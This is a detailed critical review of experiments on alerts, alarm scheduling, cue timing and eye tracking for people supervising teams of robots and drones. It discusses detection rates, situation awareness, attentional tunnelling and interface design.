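Losing the overview did not lower anyone's score, because the robots had separate tasks and no decision depended on what several of them were doing at once. The experiment therefore gives a reason to suspect that alerts weaken situation awareness, but no evidence of how much they weaken it or whether this leads to worse decisions.

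### Trust, or just being late

With six robots and no warnings, many more robots recovered on their own. Bahodi and colleagues suggest in their abstract that the harder task made people more willing to let the robots act autonomously, though they allow that people may have been too slow to step in. Slowness fits the results better. If watching six robots had made people more willing to wait, the share of unaided recoveries should have risen both with and without warnings, but it rose substantially only without them. With warnings, the share was 2.8 percentage points higher for six robots than for three, a difference that could be due to chance.

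A few participants did say they became more lenient. Two reported giving the robots more freedom when there were many of them. One of the two explained that they had been slow to notice some deviations, saw the robots return by themselves and then trusted the robots more. This participant's slowness may therefore have preceded the added trust.

The paper also reports no reliable difference in manual corrections across the four conditions (p = .152), and concludes that participants were consistent in their decision to step in. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. A straying robot can recover, stop or be corrected by the supervisor, so if the first two outcomes become more common, the percentage corrected must fall. The paper defines the measure as a percentage but describes the result as a number of corrections, so the test may have used raw counts. Either way, the result is weak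 evidence that warnings did not change people's willingness to intervene.

Seventeen of the 21 participants said they tried to correct robots themselves rather than wait for them to recover. Bahodi and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust, and some participants did say they were unsure whether a robot would recover. But the scoring would have led even someone who trusted the robots completely to do the same. Participants lost five points for each second a robot was off route, faced no penalty for correcting it, and had no other work to do, so waiting made sense only when another robot also needed help.

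Some participants did come to distrust a particular robot when the random selection picked it several times. One wanted to shut such a robot down, even if that meant losing points, so that it would no longer take up their attention. Participants also rated the robots as more capable in the six-robot rounds, although the program followed the same rules throughout. This was probably because each robot in the larger team strayed about half as often, which one participant noticed.

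Warnings also made the task feel easier. On a questionnaire, participants reported higher cognitive load with six robots than with three and lower load with warnings than without, and the effect of warnings did not depend on the number of robots. They also found it less exhausting to pick out the important information when they had warnings. So supervisors of three robots felt a benefit even though warnings did little for their results beyond the one-second gain in reaction time. A company whose operators say they like the alerts could therefore be wrong to conclude that they are catching more failures.

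### Novices in short rounds

With twelve failures a minute, supervisors had no time to get bored and good reason to keep searching. On a real shift, hours might pass between failures, and people watching an unflagged display would probably do much worse than these students did. In this respect, the experiment may underestimate the value of a correct alert. Two and a half minutes is also too short for people to settle into a routine, let alone to show how trust changes over months in which some alerts turn out to be false.

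The students' inexperience may matter too. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that in an earlier study of 27 people who guided an exploring robot by placing waypoints, the distance between robot and waypoint differed with the operator's expertise. Experts might also differ in their timing, for instance by giving a robot longer to recover on its own. If so, an alert might help them notice a problem sooner without making them correct it sooner, and a slower reaction time would not mean worse supervision.

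The robots were simple too. They failed only by veering off at the same angle, and the map always showed it. Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, asked 55 drone pilots to describe critical situations they had met or could imagine, and collected 154. Of these, 56 involved collisions, 24 lost signals and 17 battery problems. A draining battery does not show on a map of routes. For failures like that, an unflagged display may show the supervisor almost nothing, and an alert would add far more than the orange icon did.

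### Putting the warning on the map

Bahodi and colleagues make three recommendations based on their results. Interfaces should balance alerts with encouragement to keep an overview, perhaps by teaching novices to scan a display as pilots learn to scan their instruments. Monitoring well should not take much more work than monitoring badly. The display should also help people judge what the robots can handle by themselves, so they know which ones to leave alone.

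The second recommendation is the most useful because it explains the behaviour without blaming the supervisor. The students took the easiest route to a good score, which in this design meant working from the side list. Five participants proposed showing warnings on the map itself, and Bahodi and colleagues endorse the idea, for example by highlighting the faulty robot. That would draw the supervisor's eyes to the failure and keep the other robots nearby. It would help less if people still had to select the robot in the list, so it makes sense to combine map warnings with robots that users can click or drag. Some participants thought a list would still be useful with more robots, or with a map too large to show them all at once.

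None of the four conditions included a warning on the map, so this remains a reasonable guess. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, is consistent with it. The paper describes how separate camera feeds, telemetry panels and maps make it hard to keep a coherent picture of a fleet. But highlights could also narrow attention if supervisors jumped from one highlighted robot to the next and ignored the rest.

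One participant suggested showing the probability that a robot would recover unaided, to help people decide when to leave it alone. This would be useful if the robot could estimate that probability well. A farm robot, for instance, might show a high probability for wheel slip and a low one for a lost position signal. The simulated robots had only one kind of fault, so the experiment offers little guidance on how people would use such a number.

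Bahodi has continued to work on displays for robot fleets. Aalborg University lists a 2025 conference paper with several of the same colleagues, *Before It Falls*, on battery displays for drone fleets, and a 2026 doctoral thesis on multi-robot systems for safety-critical settings. The paper's title suggests a shift from flagging failures after they begin to helping people anticipate them, which could reduce the time pressure that made the orange icon so useful.

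Other groups have studied alerts that do not compete for visual attention. In the second part of their study, Knieriemen and colleagues gave eight drone pilots a printed control-room display, with drone video and a map, and asked them to design alerts for it. The pilots mostly combined visual signals, such as frames and text, with sounds such as beeps, and chose vibration less often. These designs show only what a small group preferred, and nobody tested whether they worked. Knieriemen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices controlling a single drone recognised critical situations better with a combination of sounds, icons and speech than with simple sounds or speech alone.

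Vibration may deserve more attention than the pilots gave it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles reported better situation awareness with touch-based signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals alone. Their workload ratings did not rise. A buzz can alert a supervisor to a problem while they keep looking at the map, although with six robots they would still need to find out which one has the problem. The awareness scores were self-ratings, so, like the students' interviews, they may miss cases where people lost track of a robot without realizing it.

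Real robots also get stuck in ways that are harder to recognise than a 15-degree turn. Jiang and colleagues have since tested different alert rules with a physical robot.

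## Which alarms to show and when: experiments with simulated robot teams

The students in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment could fix a robot with two clicks and had no other task. When repairs take longer and the supervisor has other work, several robots often need help at once. The designer then has to decide whether to show every alert or only one, and whether to show it as soon as a problem starts or only when the supervisor seems likely to miss the problem.

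### All the alarms or one at a time

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues report two experiments in which volunteers used a team of robots to search a simulated office building for disaster victims. Finding victims was the main task. The robots followed set routes on their own and sent back video, which appeared as a row of small pictures. To record a victim, the operator had to select the robot, work out where it was and which way its camera pointed, and mark the spot on a map. Occasionally a robot failed, and the operator had to select it and drive it by hand to the next point on its route.

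In the first experiment, 30 people with no experience of controlling robots each supervised six of them in three 15-minute sessions. In one session, a panel listed all the robots and turned a robot's tile from green to yellow when it failed. In another, the panel showed only the failure that had waited longest, and showed the next one only after the operator had dealt with it. The remaining session had no panel, so people had to spot failures in the video and on the map.

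Every failure was equally hard to repair, so the order of repairs should have made no difference. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that if a computer can steer people's attention without any added mental effort, the single alarm should work as well as the full panel, but the results contradicted this.

| Total per session | No alarms | One alarm at a time | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the operator selected failed robots | 1,210 s | 1,120 s | 933 s |
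| Time before the operator selected robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,548 s | 1,303 s |
| Time robots went without attention | 1,629 s | 1,887 s | 1,741 s |

The totals exceed the 900 seconds of a session because several robots could be waiting at once. The six robots had 5,400 seconds of running time between them. Failed robots spent about 22 per cent of that time waiting for attention without alarms and 17 per cent with all the alarms (p = .021). The paper reports no significant gain from the single alarm over having none.

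Even with the full panel, 933 seconds is a lot of waiting. Lewis and colleagues call this measure fault-detection time, but it ended only when the operator selected the robot, so it includes time when operators had seen the yellow tile but were still busy with a victim or another robot.

People with the full panel were also quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view, which is more surprising because no alarm marked victims. This was probably because they spent less time checking whether robots were stuck and more time watching the video. The result is evidence that alerts do not always draw attention away from what they leave unmarked. Despite the quicker reactions, the number of victims found, the area covered and the NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly.

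The 2014 paper gives conflicting times for the next step, from selecting a robot to marking its victim. Lewis and colleagues treat this time as a sign of situation awareness because the operator has to work out where the robot is. In the text, it was longest with all alarms (17.6 seconds) and shortest with none (14.9 seconds), but in the summary table it was shorter with all alarms than with none. The same table appears in a later analysis of the data, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues). The abstract of the original report, *Effects of alarms on control of robot teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), mentions faster detection of failures and victims but not marking times, so it can't be used to tell which result is correct.

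The text is more likely to be right, since it gives actual figures and describes the order as the reverse of that for the other measures. If so, people with alarms got to a victim's robot sooner but then took about 18 per cent longer to get their bearings. That would be a small sign that they had lost their overview, and a weak one, because the test across all three conditions found no significant difference (p = .212).

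The single alarm may have helped so little partly because it leaves out some failures. When two robots fail together, the panel shows only one, and the other stays unflagged until the operator has finished the first repair. The operator therefore cannot assume that a robot without an alarm is running.

Lewis and colleagues considered two other explanations. People may lose time because the computer chooses their next robot, or because it sends them to a distant part of the building where they have to reorient themselves. In a later analysis, they measured the distance between successively selected robots. The averages for the single alarm and the full panel were almost the same, so distance does not explain the difference.

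### Quickest repairs first

The single alarm might work better with a smarter rule for choosing which failure to show. Suppose two robots are waiting for repairs, one that takes 20 seconds and one that takes 60. If the operator does the short repair first, the robots stand idle for 20 and 80 seconds, or 100 in total. Doing the long one first leaves them idle for 60 and 80 seconds, or 140 in total. Queueing theory shows that serving the shortest job first gets the most jobs done in a given time.

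Lewis and colleagues' second experiment used this rule with eight robots and four kinds of failure: a robot stuck on an obstacle, a steering lag of two to three seconds, a frozen camera picture and a frozen position on the map. In a trial with ten people, stuck robots and frozen cameras took the least time to fix, and frozen map positions took the most. Thirty people then worked with the full panel, with a single alarm for the failure that was quickest to fix, and with a single alarm for the oldest failure.

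| Average per session | All alarms | Quickest repair first | Oldest failure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |
| Time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

With the full panel, people repaired more robots than with the oldest-first alarm but missed the most victims. They also reported more frustration, although overall workload ratings did not differ. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing among the alarms took attention away from the video.

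The number of missed victims may overstate the harm done by the full panel. People found about the same number of victims with each of the three panels (p = .896). A repaired robot brings more victims into view as it keeps moving, so some of the extra misses may be victims whom a stalled robot would never have reached. The robots travelled about 10 per cent further with the full panel than with the oldest-first alarm, though this difference could be due to chance. If the number of victims in view rose in proportion to distance, the extra travel would explain all four additional misses only if the robots had passed about 40 victims in a session with the oldest-first alarm.

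In the experiment, people missed more victims with many alarms than with one at a time. Because every session had alarms, the experiment does not show whether people would have missed fewer victims without any.

The team has drawn different conclusions from the same results. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded that a computer can schedule people's attention effectively. The 2014 paper states that the two experiments together do not confirm this. In the slides for a talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016), one of the researchers, was again positive but noted that performance had improved less than predicted.

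Much of the disagreement is about what standard to judge the quickest-first alarm by. In theory, it should have led to more repairs than the full panel, and it did not. For a designer, it may be enough that people using it repaired nearly as many robots and missed fewer victims. Neither experiment tested an obvious compromise, a full list with the quickest repairs at the top. This would show every failure and still make it easier to choose which robot to repair.

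### When more alarms mean more repairs

The third experiment in the series varied what share of failures the alarms reported. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, divided 48 students among four groups, each with six robots. Two groups had the full panel and two had the quickest-first alarm. In each pair, one group's alarms reported 90 per cent of failures and the other's 50 per cent.

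When the alarms reported 90 per cent of failures, people repaired more robots (p = .018) and more victims came into view, but people also missed a larger share of the victims in view (p = .019). This share is a better measure than the raw counts used in the second experiment, but it still depends on how many victims appear. Marking a victim takes time, so someone who can mark only a certain number in 15 minutes will miss a larger share when more appear, however well they divide their attention.

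The mouse clicks show more about what people were doing. Chien and colleagues analysed them with a hidden Markov model, which infers a few underlying states from a sequence of actions. With the full panel and 90 per cent reporting, people typically picked a failed robot from the panel, drove it to its next point, switched it back to running by itself and returned to the panel for the next one. With 50 per cent reporting, they went to the camera pictures more often. People with the single alarm selected robots from the panel so rarely that this action did not form a separate state in the model.

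Operators with a reliable full panel can therefore end up organising their whole job around repairs. Bahodi and colleagues' students worked from the side list in a similar way, but these operators had been told that victims came first. Clicks measure attention imperfectly, since someone can watch the video without clicking on it. Still, the pattern is consistent with the larger share of missed victims, and the group with the full panel and 90 per cent reporting also gave the highest workload ratings.

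The published count of repairs does not separate reported failures from unreported ones, so the experiment gives no value for u, the share of unflagged failures that people catch while working with alerts.

### Cueing only when the supervisor is likely to fail

An ordinary alarm goes off even if the operator is already looking at the problem. A team centred on the US Naval Research Laboratory built a model that predicts whether the operator will deal with a danger in time and gives a cue only if they probably won't. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) tested the model on students who each supervised five simulated drones.

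The drones flew in straight lines to targets on a map with 18 circular hazards, one of which moved to a new place every four seconds. A drone that crossed a hazard took damage, so the operator had to send it to another target or steer it around the hazard. When a drone arrived at its target, the operator had to find an object in a photograph and could not redirect any drone while doing so. The map drew each drone's route as a line, so the operator could see the danger without a cue.

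The model works as follows:

1. When a drone's route crosses a hazard, the program works out how much time there is between that moment and the predicted collision.
2. An eye tracker records how long the operator takes to look at the drone, the hazard or the drone's target.
3. The program also counts the operator's fixations on things that have nothing to do with this danger.
4. An equation combines the three quantities into a probability that the drone will take damage.
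5. If the probability passes a threshold, the hazard flashes blue. The program repeats the calculation every half second with new data.

The three quantities come from the fan-out formula with waiting times. The time to the collision represents neglect time, the delay before the first look represents the wait to be noticed, and the fixations elsewhere represent the wait in the queue. Fan-out gives one number for a whole system, whereas this model estimates from moment to moment whether a particular person is falling behind.

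*Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) directly compared alerts with an unflagged display and found that the cues halved the rate of damage. The comparison does not show that the eye tracker was needed, because a simpler cue might have worked as well.

Gartenberg and colleagues first tested whether the cue helped because it pointed to the right place. For about half of their 22 participants, the dangerous hazard flashed. For the others, the flash came at the time set by the model but on one of the 18 hazards at random. Drones took damage 1.9 times per ten-minute session with correct cues and 4.0 times with misplaced ones. There was no group without cues, so the experiment can't show whether misplaced cues did harm or just didn't help.

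The eye-tracking data also show that people can respond to an alert without fixating on it. With correct cues, participants looked at the flashing hazard 61 per cent of the time and at some part of the situation (the drone, its target or the hazard) 89 per cent of the time. So in more than a quarter of cases they looked at the drone or its target but never directly at the flash. They may have seen the flash from the corner of their eye or found the danger by themselves. Counting only fixations on the alert would have made these people seem inattentive.

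### Early cues and late cues

In their second experiment, with 45 students, Gartenberg and colleagues compared the model with a much simpler rule that made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's route crossed it. On average, the simple cue appeared 41 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard, and the model's cue appeared 27 seconds before.

Drones took damage 2.7 times per session with the simple cue and 3.8 times with the model's cue. The difference could easily be chance (p = .31), but it doesn't support using the more elaborate system. The model could still be useful where dangers are so common that flashing every one would overwhelm the operator, since it is meant to leave out those the operator is already handling. With five drones, the simple cue apparently did not overwhelm operators.

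The timing of the cue seems to have changed how people failed. Gartenberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

- In a noticing error, the operator never looks at the situation.
- In a time-out error, the operator looks too late to act.
- In a delay error, the operator looks in time, turns to something else and does not get back soon enough.

Delay errors made up a larger share of the failures with early cues. Noticing errors seemed to make up a larger share with late cues, but this fell just short of significance (p = .07), and time-out errors did not differ. Most participants had only a few failures to classify, so the exact shares mean little, but the participants' other behaviour fits this pattern. With early cues, they looked at a danger and then turned to something else about 12 times, compared with five times with late cues. They also took longer to act after looking, 7.3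 seconds instead of 5.5.

Operators with 40 seconds to spare can often reasonably delay responding to a danger. Once they had looked at a situation, they resolved it about 94 per cent of the time with either cue. An early cue lets the operator plan, but the operator then has to remember the plan. There is less to remember with a late cue, but it may come while the operator is absorbed in a photograph.

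Gartenberg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving both cues, one early so that people notice and another at the critical moment in case they have forgotten. This seems likely to work better than either cue alone, and the reminder would not need an eye tracker, because a timer could repeat the cue if nobody had changed the drone's route. Designers can choose when to give cues only if there is enough warning. Bahodi and colleagues' robots could stop six seconds after leaving their route, which left no time for a second alert.

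The results may also depend on the participants. Trained operators may be better at judging how long they can put something off. Gartenberg and colleagues also expect fewer delay errors when the consequences are more serious, and students have little reason to interrupt other work to save a simulated drone.

### What an interruption costs

Every alert interrupts the supervisor, as does much of the other work in a control room. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues had 39 people watch recorded video from either four or nine robots and report any that had stopped, were circling on the spot or kept turning from side to side. Nothing marked these faults. Each person did one two-minute round without interruptions, one with interruptions to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot, and one with interruptions to type a short message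 to a colleague.

Interruptions did not measurably change how many faults people reported or how quickly they reported them. The number of robots had a much larger effect. But if a robot failed during an interruption, while someone was typing, the response time was counted only from when they returned to the video. It therefore measures how well people resume the task and leaves out the most obvious harm of an interruption, which is that nobody is watching the robots during it.

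People also had little to remember. A robot going in circles looks wrong at a glance, and Dahiya and colleagues suggest this is one reason performance held up. In the drone task, someone who had postponed a danger had to remember to come back to it, and the delay errors show that people sometimes failed to. Interruptions are probably most harmful when the supervisor has an unfinished task to return to.

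Workload did rise, most of all with the message task, which had nothing to do with the robots. Participants also found it harder to switch to and from that task than to and from the questions about faults. For people watching nine robots, the questions about faults did not raise workload significantly compared with no interruption. The practical advice is to hold back unrelated messages while someone is monitoring. An alert about another robot is more closely related to the job and may be less disruptive, although the robot-related interruptions in this experiment were separate screens that covered the video, so they only roughly approximate an icon or a sound.

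Some researchers have tried to make it easier to return to a task. In their review of earlier work, Chien and colleagues describe a list that reminds operators what they were doing, and a history of what changed while they were away. They warn that a long list can distract people from the live task. *EyeFrame* used eye tracking to run a memory aid in real time for people handling several processes at once.

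### Muting alarms that people expect

Eye trackers can also help to reduce nuisance alarms. An alarm is a nuisance if the operator already knows it is coming, which a system might be able to detect from eye-tracking data. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tested this idea with 24 engineering students. The students watched readings from a simulated industrial plant and clicked on any they expected to set off an alarm. At the same time, they had to keep the water in a tank between two levels on another screen.

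A normal alarm highlighted the reading in yellow and played a chime. The system reduced this to a silent yellow outline if the student had fixated on the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and if the reading's behavior made an alarm predictable. Herdt and colleagues tried three criteria for predictability: the reading was close to its limit, it was fluctuating a lot, or its recent trend pointed past the limit.

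The quieter alarms did not significantly improve control of the water tank (p = .263), although students rated them as more usable than ordinary alarms. A benefit would have been hard to detect, because each 70-second trial contained only one alarm and the system muted it in just over a quarter of the trials where it could have done so.

The system's guesses about what students expected were better than chance but not good enough to rely on. The odds that a student had correctly predicted an alarm were almost four times as high when the system muted it as when it did not. Yet students had often failed to predict the alarms that the system muted. In some of these cases, they may have expected the alarm but been too busy with the tank to click. Herdt and colleagues acknowledge that in others, students may have been looking at the reading because they did not understand it. Fluctuating readings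 led to the most muting but not the best predictions, which suggests that movement drew students' attention whether or not they expected an alarm.

Muting an alarm for an operator who was puzzled by the reading is a worse mistake than leaving an expected alarm at full volume, because it weakens the signal just when the operator needs it, rather than merely annoying them. Muting the sound while keeping the full yellow highlight would be a safer place to start.

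### Learning when to highlight

The most ambitious proposal is to let a program learn when a highlight is worth showing. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) apply this to the display from Wu and Feit's gaze study, which shows four delivery drones and 32 readings. They trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score.

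The program keeps track of the true value of every reading and of the value that the user believes it to have. At each step the drones' readings change and the program chooses which of them to highlight. A model of visual attention, tuned on real people's eye movements, then gives the probability that the user will look at each reading. The simulation picks one at random according to these probabilities and corrects the user's belief about it. All the other beliefs stay as they were, and so become more and more out of date. The score for the step is

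score = − Σ (weight × |true value − believed value|) − H × (number of highlights)

The sum covers all 32 readings. A failed rotor has a weight of 100 and the distance to the target a weight of 1, so not knowing about a failed rotor counts far more. H is the penalty for a highlight, which represents distraction and the risk that people tire of alerts.

Klößner and colleagues set H, the penalty for showing a highlight for one step, at 500 points. A rotor reading is either 0 or 1, so the program loses 100 points for each step in which the user wrongly believes that a rotor is working. Leaving aside any effect on the other readings, a highlight is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the user look more than five steps sooner. If the user would probably have looked soon anyway, showing no highlight is the better choice.

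In one example, a drone met dangerous winds just as a failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor, and the program removed the highlight because the user had now seen both readings. A fixed rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have kept highlighting the wind speed. In other cases, the program showed no highlight when one would probably have helped.

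The results for the learned highlights come entirely from a simulated user, whereas the search-and-rescue, drone-hazard, interruption and plant-alarm experiments had human participants, even where the machines were simulated. No person has yet worked with the finished program, and Klößner and colleagues give examples of its behaviour rather than a measured improvement. They describe the findings as preliminary and plan tests with real users.

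The simulated user is also easier to help than a real one because it understands a reading perfectly as soon as it looks and never forgets it. Students in Herdt and colleagues' study looked at readings without foreseeing what was about to happen, and students in Gartenberg and colleagues' study looked at dangers and then failed to return to them. A program trained on the simulated user would treat both groups as fully informed and remove its highlight too soon. Useful next steps would be to add forgetting to the simulation and to keep a highlight on until the person has acted on any failure that needs action.

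## Where supervisors look: eye-tracking studies

Klößner and colleagues' model assumes that users know a reading as soon as their eyes land on it. Wu and Feit's 2024 experiment shows how far this is true of people, because it recorded gaze, key presses and answers to questions from the same 28 participants. People first fixated on a highlighted reading after about one second, sooner than on an unhighlighted one. The highlight seemed to have no effect after that first look, as the number of fixations on the reading, their length and the number of return visits did not differ significantly between situations with and without a highlight.

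The 2025 paper by Wu and Feit adds how often people noticed the problem and how well they kept track of everything else.

| Average per participant | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical situations detected | 96% | 75% |
| Time to press the space bar | 1.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Fixations on the critical reading, if detected | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Return visits to it, if detected | 2.2 | 2.7 |
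| Fixations on the readings that questions asked about | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Score on those questions | 49% | 51% |

Every participant's average response time with highlights was shorter than the fastest participant's average without them. These averages understate the gap because they leave out the situations that people missed. Counting each miss as the full 15 seconds gives averages of about 1.9 seconds with highlights and 7.6 without. The test statistic reported for the hit rates is larger than the test can produce with 28 people, so the analysis contains a mistake. But a difference of 21 percentage points over almost 1,800 situations is much too large to be chance.

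In the detection formula, these rates give f = .96 for flagged failures and u = .75 for unflagged ones. People detected 86 per cent of all failures. The highlights therefore helped if people without them would have detected fewer. That figure is unknown but probably lower, since highlights that failed half the time left people good reason to keep scanning.

The two papers report different results for what people do after the first look. In the 2025 paper, people made significantly fewer fixations on highlighted readings and returned to them significantly less often. A likely explanation is that the 2025 analysis covers only the situations people detected, while the earlier one may have covered all of them. If people hardly looked at the readings they missed, including the misses would nearly eliminate both differences, bringing the averages to about 6.1 fixations with highlights and 6.5 without,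 and to about two return visits in each case.

Wu and Feit suggest that people may examine highlighted information less thoroughly. People may also need fewer looks, since without a highlight they have to read the number and decide whether it is dangerous. The experiment can't settle this because participants only had to press the space bar, without saying which drone was in trouble or why. They pressed it roughly a third of a second after first fixating on the highlighted reading, which is long enough to notice the yellow but not to think much about the reading itself. The highlight appeared only when there was a real problem, so pressing the space bar whenever it appeared was a good strategy.

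### The other 31 readings

A highlight drew people's gaze to the critical reading, but only briefly. The reading's share of attention across the 32 readings rose to about half within a second of the highlight appearing, then fell almost to its unhighlighted level by the fifth second. Without a highlight, its share rose only to about a tenth. If people had looked at every reading equally, each would have received about 3 per cent.

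During highlighted situations, people looked about half as often at the readings they would be asked about, and moved their eyes between readings 2.5 times a second instead of 3.1. Wu and Feit report a negative correlation between attention to the critical reading and attention to the others. This is partly because the shares of attention always add up to one, so a larger share for one reading leaves less for the rest.

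People answered the questions about as well with highlights as without them. This is weak evidence that highlights don't harm situation awareness, because each participant answered only ten questions during highlighted situations and 26 during unhighlighted ones. Both scores were low, which suggests that people found it hard to remember so many readings.

People may also have had good reason to look around less. At most one reading became critical in each 15-second interval, so once they had found it, there was nothing more to detect until the next interval. Someone supervising drones can't rely on that spacing, because a second drone might fail three seconds after the first. Testing failures that close together would show whether the brief capture of attention makes people miss anything.

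Designers can partly predict how much attention a highlight will capture. Wu and Feit trained a model on the interface image, the timing of the highlight and the value of the reading. It predicted the highlighted reading's share of attention with an average error of about 5 percentage points. A general video model they adapted to the same display was off by 11 points because it underestimated the sudden peak in attention. Klößner and colleagues used a version of this less accurate model for their simulated user, which is another reason to test their learned highlights on people.

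### Warnings that people look at and do not report

Wu and Feit's participants only had to watch the readings, and the highlight appeared on the reading itself. Li and colleagues gave people a harder job and put the warnings in a separate part of the screen. The people acting as controllers were 26 postgraduate students who had spent 40 minutes learning to read an air traffic display and had to answer all 25 questions correctly on a test about the warnings. They then watched a 50-minute recording of simulated traffic and counted the aircraft that entered, took off and landed. Every so often, a line of red or blue text appeared for ten seconds, and they had to record which of eight warnings it was.

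Each student saw 189 warnings, or 4,914 for the whole group. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by combining gaze with what the students recorded:

- In 328 cases (about 7 per cent of all warnings), the student never fixated on the warning.
- In 109 cases (2 per cent), the student fixated on it but recorded nothing.
- In 95 cases (2 per cent), the student fixated on it and recorded the wrong type.

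If no data were lost, the students handled the other 89 per cent of warnings correctly. They therefore failed to look three times as often as they looked and recorded nothing. If an unmissable alert had drawn their eyes to every warning, and they had handled the extra ones as well as the rest, correct records would have risen from 89 to about 96 per cent. Reducing the remaining errors would take clearer wording, more training or a lighter workload.

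The figures for looking without registering are less certain than they appear, because Li and colleagues infer it from missing records. A student might have understood a warning and then forgotten to record it or run out of time. Unrecorded warnings seemed more common when a warning came straight after another than when it came after a gap. Li and colleagues attribute this to weakened awareness, but a student who was still recording the first warning would also have had less time for the second.

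Students made about as many fixations on the warnings they failed to record as on those they recorded correctly, and looked at them for about as long, so neither measure showed which warnings had registered. Students looked later at the warnings they failed to record, and their eyes made shorter jumps. The shorter jumps may be a result of not responding, because the measurements for recorded warnings ran until the student had made the record and so probably included the eye movement to the recording panel.

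Li and colleagues also trained a program to recognise the type of failure from gaze and warning timing, with a precision of up to 80 per cent. Cases with no fixation were easy to identify because they are defined by the absence of fixations. For warnings that students looked at but did not record, 85 per cent of the program's identifications were right, but the researchers had balanced the sample so that each outcome was about equally common. In the experiment, correct responses outnumbered such lapses by about 40 to one. If the program's errors were spread evenly across all the other warnings that students had looked at, only about one in five of its identifications would be right. A control room that repeated a warning whenever the program identified a lapse would mostly repeat warnings that people had already dealt with.

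### Nine people who never looked at the battery

People can also miss an alert for most of a minute while they concentrate on something else. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) created such a situation with a real ground robot at ISAE, an aerospace school in Toulouse, in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*. Their 13 participants, French defence staff with experience of operating robots, sat indoors and controlled the robot through a screen with a large panoramic video, a map and status panels.

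The robot drove itself to a search area and scanned for a target, a metal panel with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick to bring the robot close enough to read both messages. Partway through, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched back to driving itself and headed for base. Three things changed on the screen: the battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery", the control mode flashed twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base".

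The participants had practised dealing with this exact problem and knew they should let the robot go, but nine of the 13 kept steering it back to the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away and they took control again. They had about 50 seconds to work out why it was leaving. Afterwards, all nine said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them but that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen.

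Their eye movements support this. None of the nine glanced at the battery icon, while all four of the others did. The nine spent 95 per cent of their fixation time on the video and looked at about three of the nine areas the researchers defined. The other four spent 82 per cent of their fixation time on the video and looked at almost eight areas. The heart rates of the first group were also about 17 beats a minute above their resting level, compared with three for the others.

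Some of these differences were effects of noticing the problem, not causes of it. Once the four had stopped steering the robot, they no longer needed the video, so their gaze and heart rate could settle. But the same four had looked at more of the screen, and less at the video, from the start of the mission, which is a better clue to the cause. This fits the idea that some people are less prone to tunnelling, but a group of four is too small to establish it.

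Wu and Feit's yellow highlight and this orange battery icon are similar signals, but people detected 96 per cent of the highlighted situations, while only four in 13 noticed the low battery. The robot's operators were using a joystick, had almost reached their goal and could not safely look away from the video. The icon was also off to one side and made no sound. The experiment had no comparison group without signals, so it cannot show whether the alerts helped at all, but they clearly did not work reliably.

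The nine also had an unflagged sign of trouble, because they could see the robot driving away. They noticed this at once but misread it. They did not know the reason for the robot's behaviour, so an alert that only drew attention to the behaviour would have given them no new information.

### Taking the video away

Adding another alarm may do little for an operator who is ignoring the existing ones. The French researchers instead removed the picture that was holding the operator's attention. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) reports a test of this remedy with the same mission, and *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment and analyses the eye movements.

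Twelve people had the ordinary three signals. For another 11, the video disappeared for one second when the battery ran low. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced it for three seconds, and the video faded back in behind the text over the next three.

Eight of the 12 people with ordinary signals tunnelled, and one of them carried on with the target until the robot's battery was empty. All 11 people given the remedy noticed the low battery and understood what the robot was doing. If the remedy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. The group with ordinary signals closely resembles the 13 people in the 2012 study and may include some of them, so the two studies may not be independent evidence of how common tunnelling is.

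The remedy blanked the video, put a message where people were already looking and gave a reason for the robot's behaviour. Any one of these changes might have been enough. A natural comparison would be a line of text across the video, with the picture still visible. This would also be safer, since blanking the view of someone who is steering near an obstacle could cause an accident. That danger was not apparent in this experiment because the robot was already trying to drive itself home when the video went blank.

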